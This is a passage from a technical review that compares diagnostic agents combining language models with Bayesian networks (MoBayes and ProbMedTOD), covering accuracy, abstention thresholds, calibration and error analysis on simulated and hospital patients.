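| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 60% (46–74) | 60% (46–74) | 66% (54–80) |

The versions with small models were ahead in every comparison, by 6 to 12 patients out of 50. They were also much cheaper. A DDXPlus consultation cost about 1.4 cents with MoBayes and GPT-5.4-nano, and 19.6 cents with GPT-5.4 alone.

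The choice of language model still matters. With the same tables and 50 patients, accuracy in the PatientSim test ranged from 56% with Llama-4-Scout to 78% with GPT-5.4-nano. Kesmen and colleagues write that every version of MoBayes beat every standalone model on at least two of the three tests. But by their own combined score, the version with GPT-OSS-20B beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on only one test.

The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they account only for the choice of patients. Three runs of what appears to be the same setup, with GPT-5.4-nano and the same 50 patients, gave 78%, 76% and 70%. On AgentClinic-MedQA, scores of 76% on the first 50 patients and 70% on all 100 imply 64% on the second 50, which the larger models were not tested on.

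A larger test would have been easy to run. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen and colleagues count 134,529 test records in DDXPlus. At 1.4 cents each, 1,000 consultations would cost about $14 and reduce the margin of error from about 8 percentage points to 2.4.

### Abstention and the threshold

Evaluating an agent that can abstain requires two measures. Coverage is the share of patients who receive a diagnosis, and selective accuracy is the share of those diagnoses that are right. Raising the threshold usually increases selective accuracy and lowers coverage. The next table shows this trade-off for MoBayes with GPT-5.4-nano on the 50 PatientSim patients.

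| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 39 | 9 | 2 | 81% | 96% |
| 0.50 | 37 | 8 | 5 | 82% | 90% |
| 0.80 | 31 | 5 | 14 | 86% | 72% |
| 0.95 | 28 | 4 | 18 | 88% | 64% |

Raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.95 avoids five wrong diagnoses but loses eleven correct ones. A telephone advice line and an emergency department might reasonably choose different thresholds, and with MoBayes each could do so by changing one number. A standalone language model can also abstain, but it has no such setting.

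Kesmen and colleagues set the threshold for their main results by maximizing the harmonic mean of selective accuracy and coverage. This score weights the two equally, so an agent that diagnoses everyone and is right 70% of the time scores the same as one that diagnoses 70% of patients and is always right. In the PatientSim test, this method gave a threshold of 0.20, which lets the agent name a disease even when it assigns that disease a probability of only 20%.

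The stated probabilities are also too high. Diagnoses made at a probability of 0.95 or above should be right at least 95% of the time, but with GPT-5.4-nano, 4 of 32 were wrong. Averaged over all six language models, selective accuracy at this threshold was 88.5%. This average is weaker evidence than six independent tests would give, because all six versions faced the same 50 patients, but overconfidence is expected when a network counts related findings as separate evidence. Choosing a threshold doesn't calibrate the posteriors, although Kesmen and colleagues call their thresholds "calibrated".

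### Distrustful and confused patients

PatientSim can also play difficult patients. An overanxious patient reports symptoms they don't have, a distrustful one withholds information, a dazed one gives inconsistent answers, and a verbose one buries the facts in detail. The table gives the number of right and wrong diagnoses for 50 patients of each kind, and the rest are abstentions. The paper's main text names GPT-5.4 as the standalone model in this test, while the appendix names GPT-5.4-nano.

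| Patient | MoBayes: right | MoBayes: wrong | Standalone: right | Standalone: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 39 | 9 | 25 | 14 |
| Overanxious | 38 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Distrustful | 42 | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Dazed | 34 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Verbose | 36 | 14 | 18 | 14 |

With difficult patients, the standalone model often declined to give a diagnosis, which accounts for much of what Kesmen and colleagues describe as its collapse. It diagnosed only 18 of the 50 distrustful patients, but 89% of those diagnoses were right, about the same as for MoBayes. Declining to diagnose can be sensible when a patient withholds information.

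Over the four difficult groups, MoBayes still did better overall than the standalone model, making 88 more correct diagnoses and 12 more wrong ones. This is a net benefit unless a wrong diagnosis does more than seven times as much harm as a correct one does good. For dazed and verbose patients, though, more than a quarter of its diagnoses were wrong, and at a threshold of 0.20 it almost never abstained.

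### Where the accuracy comes from

Kesmen and colleagues argue that the gains are "architectural, not informational", meaning they come from the division of labor rather than from better medical data. The DDXPlus results can't show this because the tables come from a million records produced by the same simulator as the test patients, and that simulator's assumptions already favor a Bayesian network. GPT-5.4 had general medical knowledge but received no statistics about how DDXPlus patients present.

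Neural agents trained on the same records do even better when they receive coded answers. Fansi Tchango and colleagues trained two, which named the right disease for 97% and 99% of test patients. The better one needed fewer than seven questions on average. MoBayes has to interpret sentences, which is harder, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But they show that DDXPlus is easy for almost any system that has learned from its records. A fair test of the architecture would pair such a neural agent with the same language model and compare it with the Bayesian network.

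The standalone models were also at a disadvantage because they weren't given the list of 49 possible diseases, and any diagnosis outside it counted as wrong. Kesmen and colleagues tested a version with the list, which scored 40% and 45% on the two DDXPlus tests. They conclude that providing the list doesn't close the gap, but this version used only GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro might have used the list better.

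The researchers tuned each threshold on the same patients they used for scoring, which is another possible source of bias, but the effect is small. The tuning doesn't affect how often the right disease ranked first. In the PatientSim test, it raised GPT-5.4-nano's combined score by only about 0.4 points compared with never abstaining.

The most informative test removes the data advantage. GPT-5.4 wrote the probability tables for 18 diseases and supplied the symptom probabilities for 50 simulated patients. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same for a second set. In the table, the combined score is the harmonic mean of selective accuracy and coverage.

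| System | Right disease first | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4's tables and patients** | | |
| MoBayes with GPT-5.4-nano | 70% | 83 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 72% | 84 |
| GPT-5.4-nano alone | 52% | 48 |
| Same tables, every finding known | 76% | |
| **Gemini's tables and patients** | | |
| MoBayes with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 64% | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 70% | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite alone | 62% | 75 |
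| Same tables, every finding known | 74% | |

The large models now match MoBayes or lead it by a few patients, even though the simulator drew each finding independently, as naive Bayes assumes. This is strong evidence that the DDXPlus tables produced most of MoBayes's earlier lead. The AgentClinic-MedQA results also support this conclusion. GPT-5.4-nano wrote the tables for that test, and MoBayes did no better than the same model prompted to reason step by step, even though the list of findings came partly from patient descriptions supplied with the benchmark.

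The architecture seems to help small models. It raised GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy from 52% to 70%, although Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite diagnosed only one more patient correctly. Saley and colleagues also found larger gains for smaller models with ProbMedTOD, although choosing questions by information gain did badly in their tests. Even without higher accuracy, the architecture is useful because it roughly matches an expensive model at about a tenth of the price per token and produces a posterior that an auditor can recompute.

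MoBayes may also perform more evenly across rare and common diseases. With GPT-5.4's tables, MoBayes had a combined score of 84 for rare diseases and 83 for common ones, while GPT-5.4 alone scored 75 and 95. These differences are uncertain because each group includes only some of the 50 test patients.

As with Guan and Baral's system, a hospital can change the tables without retraining anything, but the tables have to suit the patients. Accuracy fell from 70% to 52% when Kesmen and colleagues used GPT-5.4's tables on Gemini's patients, and from 64% to 42% when they used Gemini's tables on GPT-5.4's patients.

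For the 45 findings on both lists, the two models' probability estimates differed by only 0.07 on average. However, GPT-5.4 listed 160 findings and Gemini 89, and each set of tables covered only about half of the other set's patient findings. The drop therefore probably comes mainly from missing vocabulary. A hospital adapting MoBayes would need to check that its tables include the symptoms its patients report, as well as how common those symptoms are.

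OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these comparisons are weak evidence about the best standalone models in December 2026. A stronger language model would probably help MoBayes too, by reading answers more accurately, but the tables would still cap its accuracy. That cap was 76% and 74% in the tests with model-written tables.

### Errors in reading the patient's words

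Across the six language models, MoBayes made 83 wrong diagnoses on the 50 PatientSim patients. Kesmen and colleagues sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Several false positives: "yes" recorded for findings the patient didn't have | 41 |
| Wrong value recorded for a finding the patient did have | 4 |
| Tables too weak to separate the leading diseases, even with every finding known | 16 |
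| Right disease still in the top three at the end | 12 |
| Right disease outside the top three | 10 |

Half of the errors involved false positives, counting only cases with more than two. Successful consultations averaged 1.3 false positives, and failed ones averaged 3.5. The number of such errors ranged by language model from 4 with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 11 with Gemma 4.

Some of these errors probably came from the simulated patient. The simulator is supposed to say "I'm not sure" about anything outside its record, but Kesmen and colleagues noticed that it sometimes invents a plausible answer. The language model can also misread a truthful answer or change a question's meaning when wording it, as with the heartbreaking pain. Someone reading the full conversation log could tell a misread answer from a badly worded question. Finding an invented answer also requires the patient's true record,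 which exists only in a simulation.

Such errors are hard to see in the audit trail, which starts with the coded answer. In the worked example, a false "yes" to lung rales raises the probability of pneumonia from 0.295 to 0.857, and a fever then raises it to 0.905, which is enough for a diagnosis. The trail is identical to that of a patient who really has rales and pneumonia.

Soft evidence doesn't prevent this, because the program gives a clear "yes" full weight. A lower weight would help. Successful consultations had 1.3 false positives in a dozen or more questions, so it is realistic to assume a false "yes" for one in ten absent findings. Under the soft-evidence formula, this corresponds to c = 0.9 for even the firmest "yes". The answer about rales would then raise the probability of pneumonia to 0.68 instead of 0.857, and the agent would need more evidence before naming it. Recorded denials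 could keep nearly full weight, since the analysis found far fewer false negatives.

### Checking a reading against the network

Another remedy is to compare each reading with what the Bayesian network predicts. Rabaey, Tench and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence*, using clinical notes from SimSUM, a set of 10,000 simulated patients with respiratory complaints. A neural classifier reads the doctor's note and estimates the probability that the patient has a symptom, such as pain. A Bayesian network separately estimates this probability from the coded record, which includes diagnoses, the season and prescriptions.

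The standard way to combine the two is virtual evidence, the method on which MoBayes bases its soft evidence. With t for the text estimate and b for the network's, the probability of the symptom is:

t × b ÷ [t × b + (1 − t) × (1 − b)]

If the text estimate is 0.8 and the network's estimate is 0.3, the result is 0.24 ÷ 0.38 = 0.63. A text estimate of 0.5 has no effect here, whereas in MoBayes an answer with c = 0.5 still counts as evidence for the finding.

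Virtual evidence has the same weakness as a firm "yes" in MoBayes, because a confident but wrong reading can overwhelm the network. Rabaey and colleagues therefore add a consistency node, a small table that records how often patients in the training data really had the symptom when the two sources agreed or disagreed. Their illustration uses four invented patients:

| Text | Network | Probability that the patient has the symptom |
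|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.22 |
| no | yes | 0.49 |
| yes | no | 0.76 |
| yes | yes | 0.88 |

For a new patient, the program averages these four values, weighted by the probability of each row. If the text gives a probability of 0.1 and the network gives 0.8, the weights are 0.18, 0.72, 0.02 and 0.08, and the result is 0.48. Virtual evidence alone would give 0.31. An auditor can check both calculations by hand.

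One SimSUM patient had a cold with pain, but the note didn't mention the pain. The text classifier gave pain a probability of 5%, and the network gave it 83%. Combining virtual evidence with the consistency node gave 40%, which is closer to the truth than the classifier's estimate but still too low.

Rabaey and colleagues found a modest average benefit, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth. For fever, the combined method reduced this error by 13% compared with reading the text alone with 654 training patients, but by only 4% with 8,000. Results were worse for pain that was present but not mentioned in the note. With 8,000 training patients, the text classifier's error was 0.867. Adding only virtual evidence raised it to 0.909, adding only the consistency node lowered it to 0.818, and adding both gave 0.868, no better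 than the text classifier alone.

MoBayes would suit this approach because it already computes the probability of each answer when it scores a question. Simulated conversations could supply the training data, since their true findings are known. But the consistency node estimates whether a symptom is present, and MoBayes needs evidence about the disease. The network's prediction of a symptom already reflects its current disease probabilities, so feeding the combined estimate back into the network would count those probabilities twice.

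A safer use would be for the agent to ask again whenever the program records a "yes" to which the network gave a very low probability. This would add a few questions and could catch many false positives. The agent shouldn't simply discount such answers, because an unexpected "yes" can be the most valuable answer in a consultation, as in the earlier pneumothorax example.

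## ProbMedTOD: a language model that chooses questions using a Bayesian network

ProbMedTOD, which Saley and colleagues developed at IIT Delhi and IBM Research, gives its language model much more control than MoBayes does. A Bayesian network computes the posterior after every answer, but the language model makes the decisions and can disagree with the network each time. The team built the system for small language models, which hospitals may prefer for privacy and cost. It made those models considerably more accurate but barely improved large ones.

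### The three agents

The first agent, the BayesNet Agent, processes each reply from the patient in four steps:

1. A language model decides whether the reply mentions a symptom, a risk factor or neither.
2. SapBERT, a small model that matches medical terms by meaning, finds up to ten similar symptoms and ten similar risk factors in the network.
3. The language model marks each of these as confirmed, denied or not mentioned.
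4. The program recomputes the posterior from all the answers so far.

ProbMedTOD compares the patient's whole reply with the network's terms, so it can record information the patient volunteers, which MoBayes ignores. However, it does not use soft evidence, so an answer of "I think so" about lung rales counts either fully or not at all.

The Policy Agent then receives the leading diseases with their posteriors, the conversation, the list of possible diseases and the questions already asked. Its prompt describes the posteriors as "hints" and instructs it to prefer questions that could confirm or exclude the leading diseases, but to move on if the conversation contradicts a hint. The agent may stop after five questions and can ask at most 60. The Diagnosis Agent then uses the conversation and the final posteriors to produce a ranked list of five diseases.

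An auditor can recompute every posterior from the coded answers and the probability tables. But the posteriors don't determine the next question, when to stop questioning, or the diagnosis. For each of those decisions, the record contains only a paragraph of the language model's reasoning, which may leave out what influenced the choice. For example, an auditor could confirm that pneumonia had a probability of 0.857 and still not know why the agent asked about travel.

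The posterior is still useful for checking the final list. If the network gave the top disease on that list a probability of 2%, the disagreement is on record and a doctor can look into it. The agent can also be right to depart from the posterior. Saley and colleagues allow this so that the agent can use facts the network has no variable for, and can recover when the posterior doesn't fit the conversation.

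### Building a network from patient notes

The team builds each network automatically, from a given list of diseases and between 66 and 144 patient notes. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google language model, does most of the work in three stages:

1. **Terms.** The model extracts symptoms and five kinds of risk factor from the notes: past illnesses, family history, exposures, habits and travel. A program groups similar terms, and the model merges synonyms such as "wheeze" and "wheezing" and drops vague entries such as "feeling unwell".
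2. **Arrows.** For each disease, the model searches for reference pages from sources such as Britain's National Health Service and selects the best one. It keeps an arrow between the disease and a symptom or risk factor only if that page supports it.
3. **Probabilities.** The model estimates a number for every disease and every arrow from its general medical knowledge.

| | DDXPlus | Lung diseases | Abdominal diseases |
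|---|---|---|---|
| Notes used | 144 | 66 | 100 |
| Diseases | 49 | 17 | 4 |
| Symptoms | 104 | 47 | 13 |
| Risk factors | 70 | 47 | 15 |
| Arrows from diseases to symptoms | 621 | 178 | 28 |
| Arrows from risk factors to diseases | 218 | 149 | 19 |
| Cost | $16.28 | $7.94 | $5.69 |

The DDXPlus network needed 888 estimates, so the whole process cost less than two cents per estimate. Each network took about four hours to build, whereas the QMR knowledge base took about 25 person-years.

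An auditor can trace an arrow in the network to a reference page, which is better than relying on BR-Agent's raw counts. A language model can also produce arrows from what it learned in training, but a doctor would then have no page to check. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one prompting method reproduced two small benchmark networks exactly, but those networks are long-published teaching examples, so the model may have memorized them.

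The probabilities have no source, and the model is prompted not to explain its estimates. An auditor who finds a 40% probability of chest pain in pneumonia therefore has no source or explanation to check.

### How good a language model's estimates are

*Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) tested such estimates on 80 published networks from healthcare, finance and other fields. The researchers gave language models the arrows and asked for the probabilities. Most models' answers were closer to the published tables than equal probabilities were. GPT-4o did best on medical networks. When they instead used the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next words, as BED-LLM does, the results were worse than random numbers.

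Their best method mixes the model's estimate with a few real cases:

probability = (α × model's estimate + cases with the finding) ÷ (α + all cases)

Here α is the number of cases that the model's estimate counts as. Suppose the model estimates the probability of lung rales in pneumonia at 0.70, α is 10, and a hospital finds rales in 8 of 20 pneumonia patients. The entry becomes (7 + 8) ÷ 30 = 0.50. Across the 80 networks, an estimate corrected with three samples was more accurate than one based on 30 samples alone.

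ProbMedTOD does not use its notes this way, because Saley and colleagues consider them too few and unrepresentative. Their caution is reasonable, since the other study sampled its data directly from the correct network, with no missing values, while a doctor's note omits many symptoms. But with the formula, a hospital could improve the tables gradually, and an auditor could see how much of each entry came from patient data. Nafar and colleagues warn that being more accurate than equal probabilities doesn't make an estimate good enough for healthcare, and that such estimates should serve only as a starting point.

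### Risk factors and the fixed leak

In the network's upper layer, the noisy-OR rule lets risk factors change the prior of each disease:

P(disease | risk factors) = 1 − (1 − baseline) × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × …

The baseline is the share of adults who have the disease at a given moment, and there is one r for each linked risk factor that the patient has. In one published interview, a patient who vomits after coughing mentions contact with someone who has whooping cough, and the probability of whooping cough rises from 48% to 91%. Its probability relative to each of the other leading diseases becomes about 10.7 times as high as before. A doctor can judge whether contact really raises the risk elevenfold.

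The prompt has the language model estimate r as the share of people with the risk factor who have the disease. This causes a systematic error, because that share already includes people who would have had the disease anyway, and the formula then adds the baseline again. If 1% of all adults and 1.2% of smokers had a disease, the network would give a smoker a probability of 2.2%. For someone with three risk factors this weak, it would give 4.5%. Removing the baseline from each r before applying the formula would correct this.

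In the lower layer, where the network uses Guan and Baral's one-disease shortcut, the fixed leak of 0.001 means that a missing arrow can nearly rule out the right disease. Suppose the right disease has a probability of 0.90, the only alternative has a probability of 0.10, and the patient reports a headache. If the reference page for the right disease doesn't mention headaches, the arrow is missing and the network gives a headache a probability of 0.001 in that disease. If half of patients with the other disease have headaches, this one answer lowers the probability of the right disease from 0.90 to 0.02.

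Middleton and colleagues found decades earlier that giving every finding the same tiny leak significantly worsened the QMR network's rankings. With a separate leak for each symptom, higher for common complaints such as headache and tiredness, ProbMedTOD's network would lower a disease's probability much less when a patient reports a symptom that the disease doesn't explain.

### Results for small and large models

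The main tests used 882 simulated patients from DDXPlus and 197 patients with lung disease from MIMIC-IV, a collection of real hospital records. A language model played each patient, using the case or discharge note. The team removed hospital cases in which the recorded diagnosis code didn't clearly match the note, so the remaining ones were probably easier than average.

The main measure is mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score over all cases. A case scores 1 if the right disease comes first on the final list, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/5 if it comes fifth and 0 if it is missing.

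| Language model | DDXPlus: alone | DDXPlus: with network | Lung: alone | Lung: with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 4B | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 122B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The number in most model names is the model's size in billions of parameters. The gains of 0.09 to 0.11 for the two small Qwen models are statistically significant. With the network, Qwen3 8B ranked the correct disease first in 48% of DDXPlus cases, up from 37% without it, which is about 97 more patients. On the lung cases, the share rose from 38% to 49%, or about 22 more patients.

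Part of this gain could come from having medical text to consult. To test that, Saley and colleagues gave the models passages from the same reference pages instead of the network. On DDXPlus, the passages raised Qwen3 8B's score from 0.47 to 0.49, while the network raised it to 0.56. The difference was smaller on the lung cases, where the model scored 0.57 with the passages, 0.60 with the network and 0.57 with both. The network also contains Gemini's probability estimates, which the pages do not, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the Bayesian calculation from that of the extra knowledge.

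A larger language model is a simpler way to get the same accuracy. Qwen3 32B without a Bayesian network did better on DDXPlus than Qwen3 8B with one, and about as well on the lung cases. The network therefore makes most sense for hospitals that can't run or pay for a larger model.

Saley and colleagues suggest that large models gain little because they already do most of the diagnostic reasoning. The quality of the network probably matters too. Gemini 3.8 Flash generated the network's probabilities, so when it uses the network, it mostly gets back a simplified version of its own estimates. When given the evidence from the test cases, the network alone ranked the right disease first in only 38% of DDXPlus cases, compared with 70% for Gemini alone, so it is unlikely to help Gemini.

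A better network might still help a large model. A network built from a million DDXPlus cases raised Qwen3 4B to 0.70, close to the 0.75 of the 122B model alone. The published results don't include a large model with that network, so the finding that gains shrink as the language model improves is well supported only for automatic networks.

### Better questions and better final rankings

The network could improve the questions or the final ranking. To separate these effects, the team first gave the posterior only to the Policy Agent, then to both agents.

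| | No network | Posterior for questions only | Posterior for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, DDXPlus | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B, DDXPlus | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 4B, lung | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B, lung | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Better questions added 0.01 to 0.06, and using the posterior in the final ranking added another 0.04 to 0.08. The second gain was larger in three of the four comparisons. AMIE's advantage over doctors also came more from interpreting the answers than from asking better questions. ProbMedTOD's gains show that the posterior influences the language model's decisions on average, but not that it influenced any particular decision.

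The language model and the Bayesian network diagnosed more accurately together than either did alone, so they seem to make different mistakes. On DDXPlus, Qwen3 4B put the right disease first in 37% of cases, the network did so in 38%, and the two together did so in 47%.

Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, found the same with a much cruder method. For 719 diagnosis questions from US medical licensing exams, they counted how often each disease and symptom appear near each other in web text, then applied Bayes' rule as if the symptoms were independent. This method answered 46.7% of the questions correctly, against 44.1% for OLMo 7B, a small language model trained on the same text. At least one of the two was right on 66% of questions, but a simple combination reached only 47.3%. Two useful sources of evidence can be hard to combine because the system needs a way to choose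 between them when they disagree. When the two methods agreed, they were right 65% of the time, so an agent like ProbMedTOD could treat disagreement as a reason to ask more questions or call a doctor.

### Noisy patients

The network still helped the three small models by 0.02 to 0.07 on DDXPlus and the lung cases when the simulated patients were noisy. These patients sometimes guess or are unsure about things the case doesn't mention, instead of always denying them. Qwen3 4B's gain on DDXPlus fell from 0.10 to 0.02, while Gemini lost 0.02 on DDXPlus and 0.04 on the lung cases.

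On a third set of 599 hospital patients with one of four abdominal diseases, the network lowered accuracy for four of the six models when the patients were noisy. Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell from 64% to 58%.

On the abdominal cases, Qwen3 8B without the network was right more often with noisy patients (64%) than with standard ones (52%), so the noisy patients aren't simply a harder version of the standard ones. The noisy patients' guesses may help the model because they are designed to fit the diagnosis, and the standard patients' automatic denials may mislead it. Real patients may do neither, so these tests are weak evidence of how the system would cope with them.

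### When the network's list omits the right disease

Saley and colleagues also divided the cases by whether the right disease was on the network's list at the end of the interview. The table shows how the network changed the mean reciprocal rank in each group. The last column, calculated from these figures, shows the share of cases in which the list would have to include the right disease for the network to raise the mean reciprocal rank overall.

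| | Right disease on the list | Change when listed | Change when missing | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, DDXPlus | 71% | +0.21 | −0.17 | 45% |
| Gemini, DDXPlus | 78% | +0.05 | −0.23 | 82% |
| Qwen3 4B, lung | 82% | +0.14 | −0.13 | 48% |
| Gemini, lung | 91% | +0.01 | −0.23 | 96% |

A network that lists the right disease half the time already helps the small model. It helps Gemini only if it is almost always right, because a good list improves Gemini's results slightly while a bad one makes them much worse. The prompt allows Gemini to ignore a misleading hint, but this evidently doesn't protect it well.

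The losses may somewhat overstate the effect of leaving the right disease off the list. A problem in the interview, such as a misread answer, makes the right disease more likely to drop off the list and also makes the final diagnosis more likely to be wrong. Some of the loss in the "missing" group would then come from the interview instead of the list. A cleaner test would take a finished interview, replace its list with one that omits the right disease, and rerun only the Diagnosis Agent.

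### Why information gain did badly

In another version, a program chose the question with the highest expected information gain, as in MoBayes. This version did worse than letting the language model choose in six of eight comparisons and tied in one. With Qwen3 8B on the lung cases, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.60 for the full system and 0.49 for the language model without the network. It did better only with Nemotron Nano, the weakest model, on DDXPlus, where it scored 0.39, compared with 0.31 when the language model chose.

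Saley and colleagues blame the search's one-question lookahead. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) prove in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* that choosing each test by its one-step information gain can take many times more tests than the best plan. This method fails in their examples because some tests reveal far more together than the sum of what each reveals alone.

That can't happen under this network's own assumptions. Once findings are independent within each disease, asking question A first can only reduce what question B is expected to add:

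average gain from B after A = gain from B alone − information that A and B share

Looking ahead can still help, because the answer to A may show which question to ask next. But a more likely cause of the poor results is that the information gain formula assumes the network's probabilities are correct. If the network wrongly gives one disease 99%, almost every question appears to have little value, and the program chooses between them by tiny differences. A language model can detect that the conversation doesn't fit that disease and ask about something else. This would also explain why the formula helped only the weakest model, whose own choices were worse than the flawed network's. Running the same test with the network built from a million cases would show which explanation is right.

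### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

ProbMedTOD is the first system discussed here whose developers measured the calibration of the network itself. Saley and colleagues gave the network the evidence from each test case and checked the probability it gave its leading disease against whether that disease was correct. The network's Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.39 on DDXPlus and 0.44 on the lung cases. Always stating a confidence of 50% would have scored 0.25, so the posteriors were badly overconfident.

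Counting related findings as separate evidence is one likely cause. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a patient has myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The extracted findings include muscle weakness, difficulty climbing stairs and diminished motor strength, which are largely the same problem counted three times. Their method gave its answer a probability above 99% on 27% of the exam questions, but only 59% of those answers were right. In ProbMedTOD, the tiny leak probability makes this worse, because a single missing arrow can shift the odds several hundredfold.

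The team corrected the posteriors with temperature scaling, a method that *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) introduced for neural networks. For a posterior, it works as follows:

scaled probability = probability^(1/T) ÷ (sum of the same quantity over all diseases)

The program fits a single temperature, T, on separate cases. A value above 1 brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. The fitted values were 4.99 for DDXPlus and 6.85 for the lung network. At a temperature of 5, a finding that is 32 times as likely with one disease as with another counts as only twice as likely. In the earlier worked example, the final probability of pneumonia would fall from 0.905 to 0.53.

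| | DDXPlus | Lung |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score before scaling | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Brier score after scaling | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Share of cases with the right disease first | 38% | 27% |
| Brier score if the network always stated that share | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Scaling greatly improves the score, but the last row shows that the scaled probabilities still barely separate right diagnoses from wrong ones. A network that gave 38% confidence for every DDXPlus patient would score 0.24, almost as good as 0.22, so most of the improvement comes from lowering confidence overall. The scaled probabilities would be a poor basis for deciding when to stop or abstain.

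A more flexible correction, such as the beta calibration used in *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, might do slightly better. Beta calibration has three fitted numbers instead of one and can adjust high and low probabilities differently. But no formula applied to the final probability can identify which patients' probabilities are wrong because the network is missing an arrow.

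The published interviews show unscaled posteriors, such as 99.93% for whooping cough, so the language model apparently received the overconfident numbers. Giving it temperature-scaled posteriors might reduce the losses when the network is wrong, and would be easy to test. The best temperature probably changes during an interview, since the network can double-count evidence only after it has received more than one answer.

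### Which part of the network matters most

Saley and colleagues looked for the weakest part of the automatic process by replacing its terms, arrows and probabilities, one after another, with those of the network built from a million DDXPlus cases.

| Network | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Fully automatic | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Correct terms | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Correct terms and arrows | 0.67 | 0.66 |
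| Correct terms, arrows and probabilities | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Correct arrows made the largest difference, 0.12 to 0.13. Correct terms alone were no better than the fully automatic network, and correct probabilities added 0.03 to 0.05. These gains may depend on the order in which the corrections were made, since the team did not test correct probabilities with the automatic arrows.

The fixed leak helps explain why arrows matter so much. If the model estimates a symptom at 40% when the truth is 60%, its probability for a "yes" is off by a factor of 1.5. If the arrow is missing, the model uses the leak instead and is off by a factor of 600. The automatic process relies on one reference page per disease, and a page for the public won't mention every symptom. The knowledge base behind DDXPlus, by contrast, draws on more than 20,000 medical papers, according to Fansi Tchango and colleagues. Using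 several pages for each disease would be an easy improvement. "Correct" here means correct for DDXPlus, so some of the gain may come from matching that dataset's simulator rather than real medicine.

Gemini's probability estimates for symptoms were only slightly better than chance. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference network's probabilities, where lower is better, was 0.38. Random numbers drawn from a bell curve with a fitted average and spread scored 0.41, and completely random numbers scored 0.50. Saley and colleagues take this as support for the estimates, but 0.38 against 0.41 is weak support. Individual entries are not reliable enough for an auditor to treat as medical facts, even though the network as a whole is useful for guiding a small model.

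### The bronchiectasis interview

One published lung case shows how the network and the language model interact. The patient has bronchiectasis, a disease in which damaged airways collect mucus and become infected, and begins by saying that breathing is a struggle. Without the network, a small Qwen3 model asked about travel and blood clots and wrongly ranked pulmonary embolism as the most likely diagnosis. The interview went differently when the model used the network, and the table shows the posteriors at four points.

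| | Bronchiectasis | Pneumonitis | Pulmonary edema | Asthma | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the opening complaint | 8.35% | 13.23% | not in first five | 37.71% | not in first five |
| After question 1: cough, smoking | 65.56% | 21.31% | 6.82% | not in first five | 2.10% |
| Before and after question 12: earlier lung disease | 57.42% | 32.78% | 5.47% | 3.94% | 0.23% |
| After question 13: worse breathing, chest pain, dizziness | 63.77% | 25.48% | 6.07% | 4.38% | 0.15% |

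In reply to the first question, the patient reported a cough with a little blood and denied smoking. Bronchiectasis went from less than a quarter as probable as asthma to at least 31 times as probable. The network must therefore have assigned this reply a probability at least 140 times as high with bronchiectasis as with asthma. A ratio that large suggests that the network has no arrow from asthma to coughing up blood, so that with asthma only the leak could account for the blood. A doctor may agree that the blood is evidence against asthma, but would probably not set the ratio that high.

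At question 12, the agent asked about earlier lung disease, and the patient replied that they had bronchiectasis and had lost part of a lung to it in childhood. This was the most important answer in the interview, but it changed none of the posteriors. Either the network has no variable for an earlier diagnosis of bronchiectasis, or the BayesNet Agent failed to match the reply to it. The language model could still use the answer because it had access to the conversation, which is the best argument for letting it depart from the posterior.

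The next reply did change the posteriors. The patient said their breathing had become worse and denied chest pain and dizziness. The ratios between bronchiectasis, pulmonary edema and asthma stayed the same, but relative to them, pneumonitis fell to 0.70 times its earlier value and tuberculosis to about 0.6 times. This would happen if the network recorded a "no" to a symptom, most likely chest pain, that occurs in 30% of pneumonitis patients and about 40% of tuberculosis patients and has no arrow from the other three diseases. An auditor can work out these percentages from the printed posteriors alone, then check them against the table.

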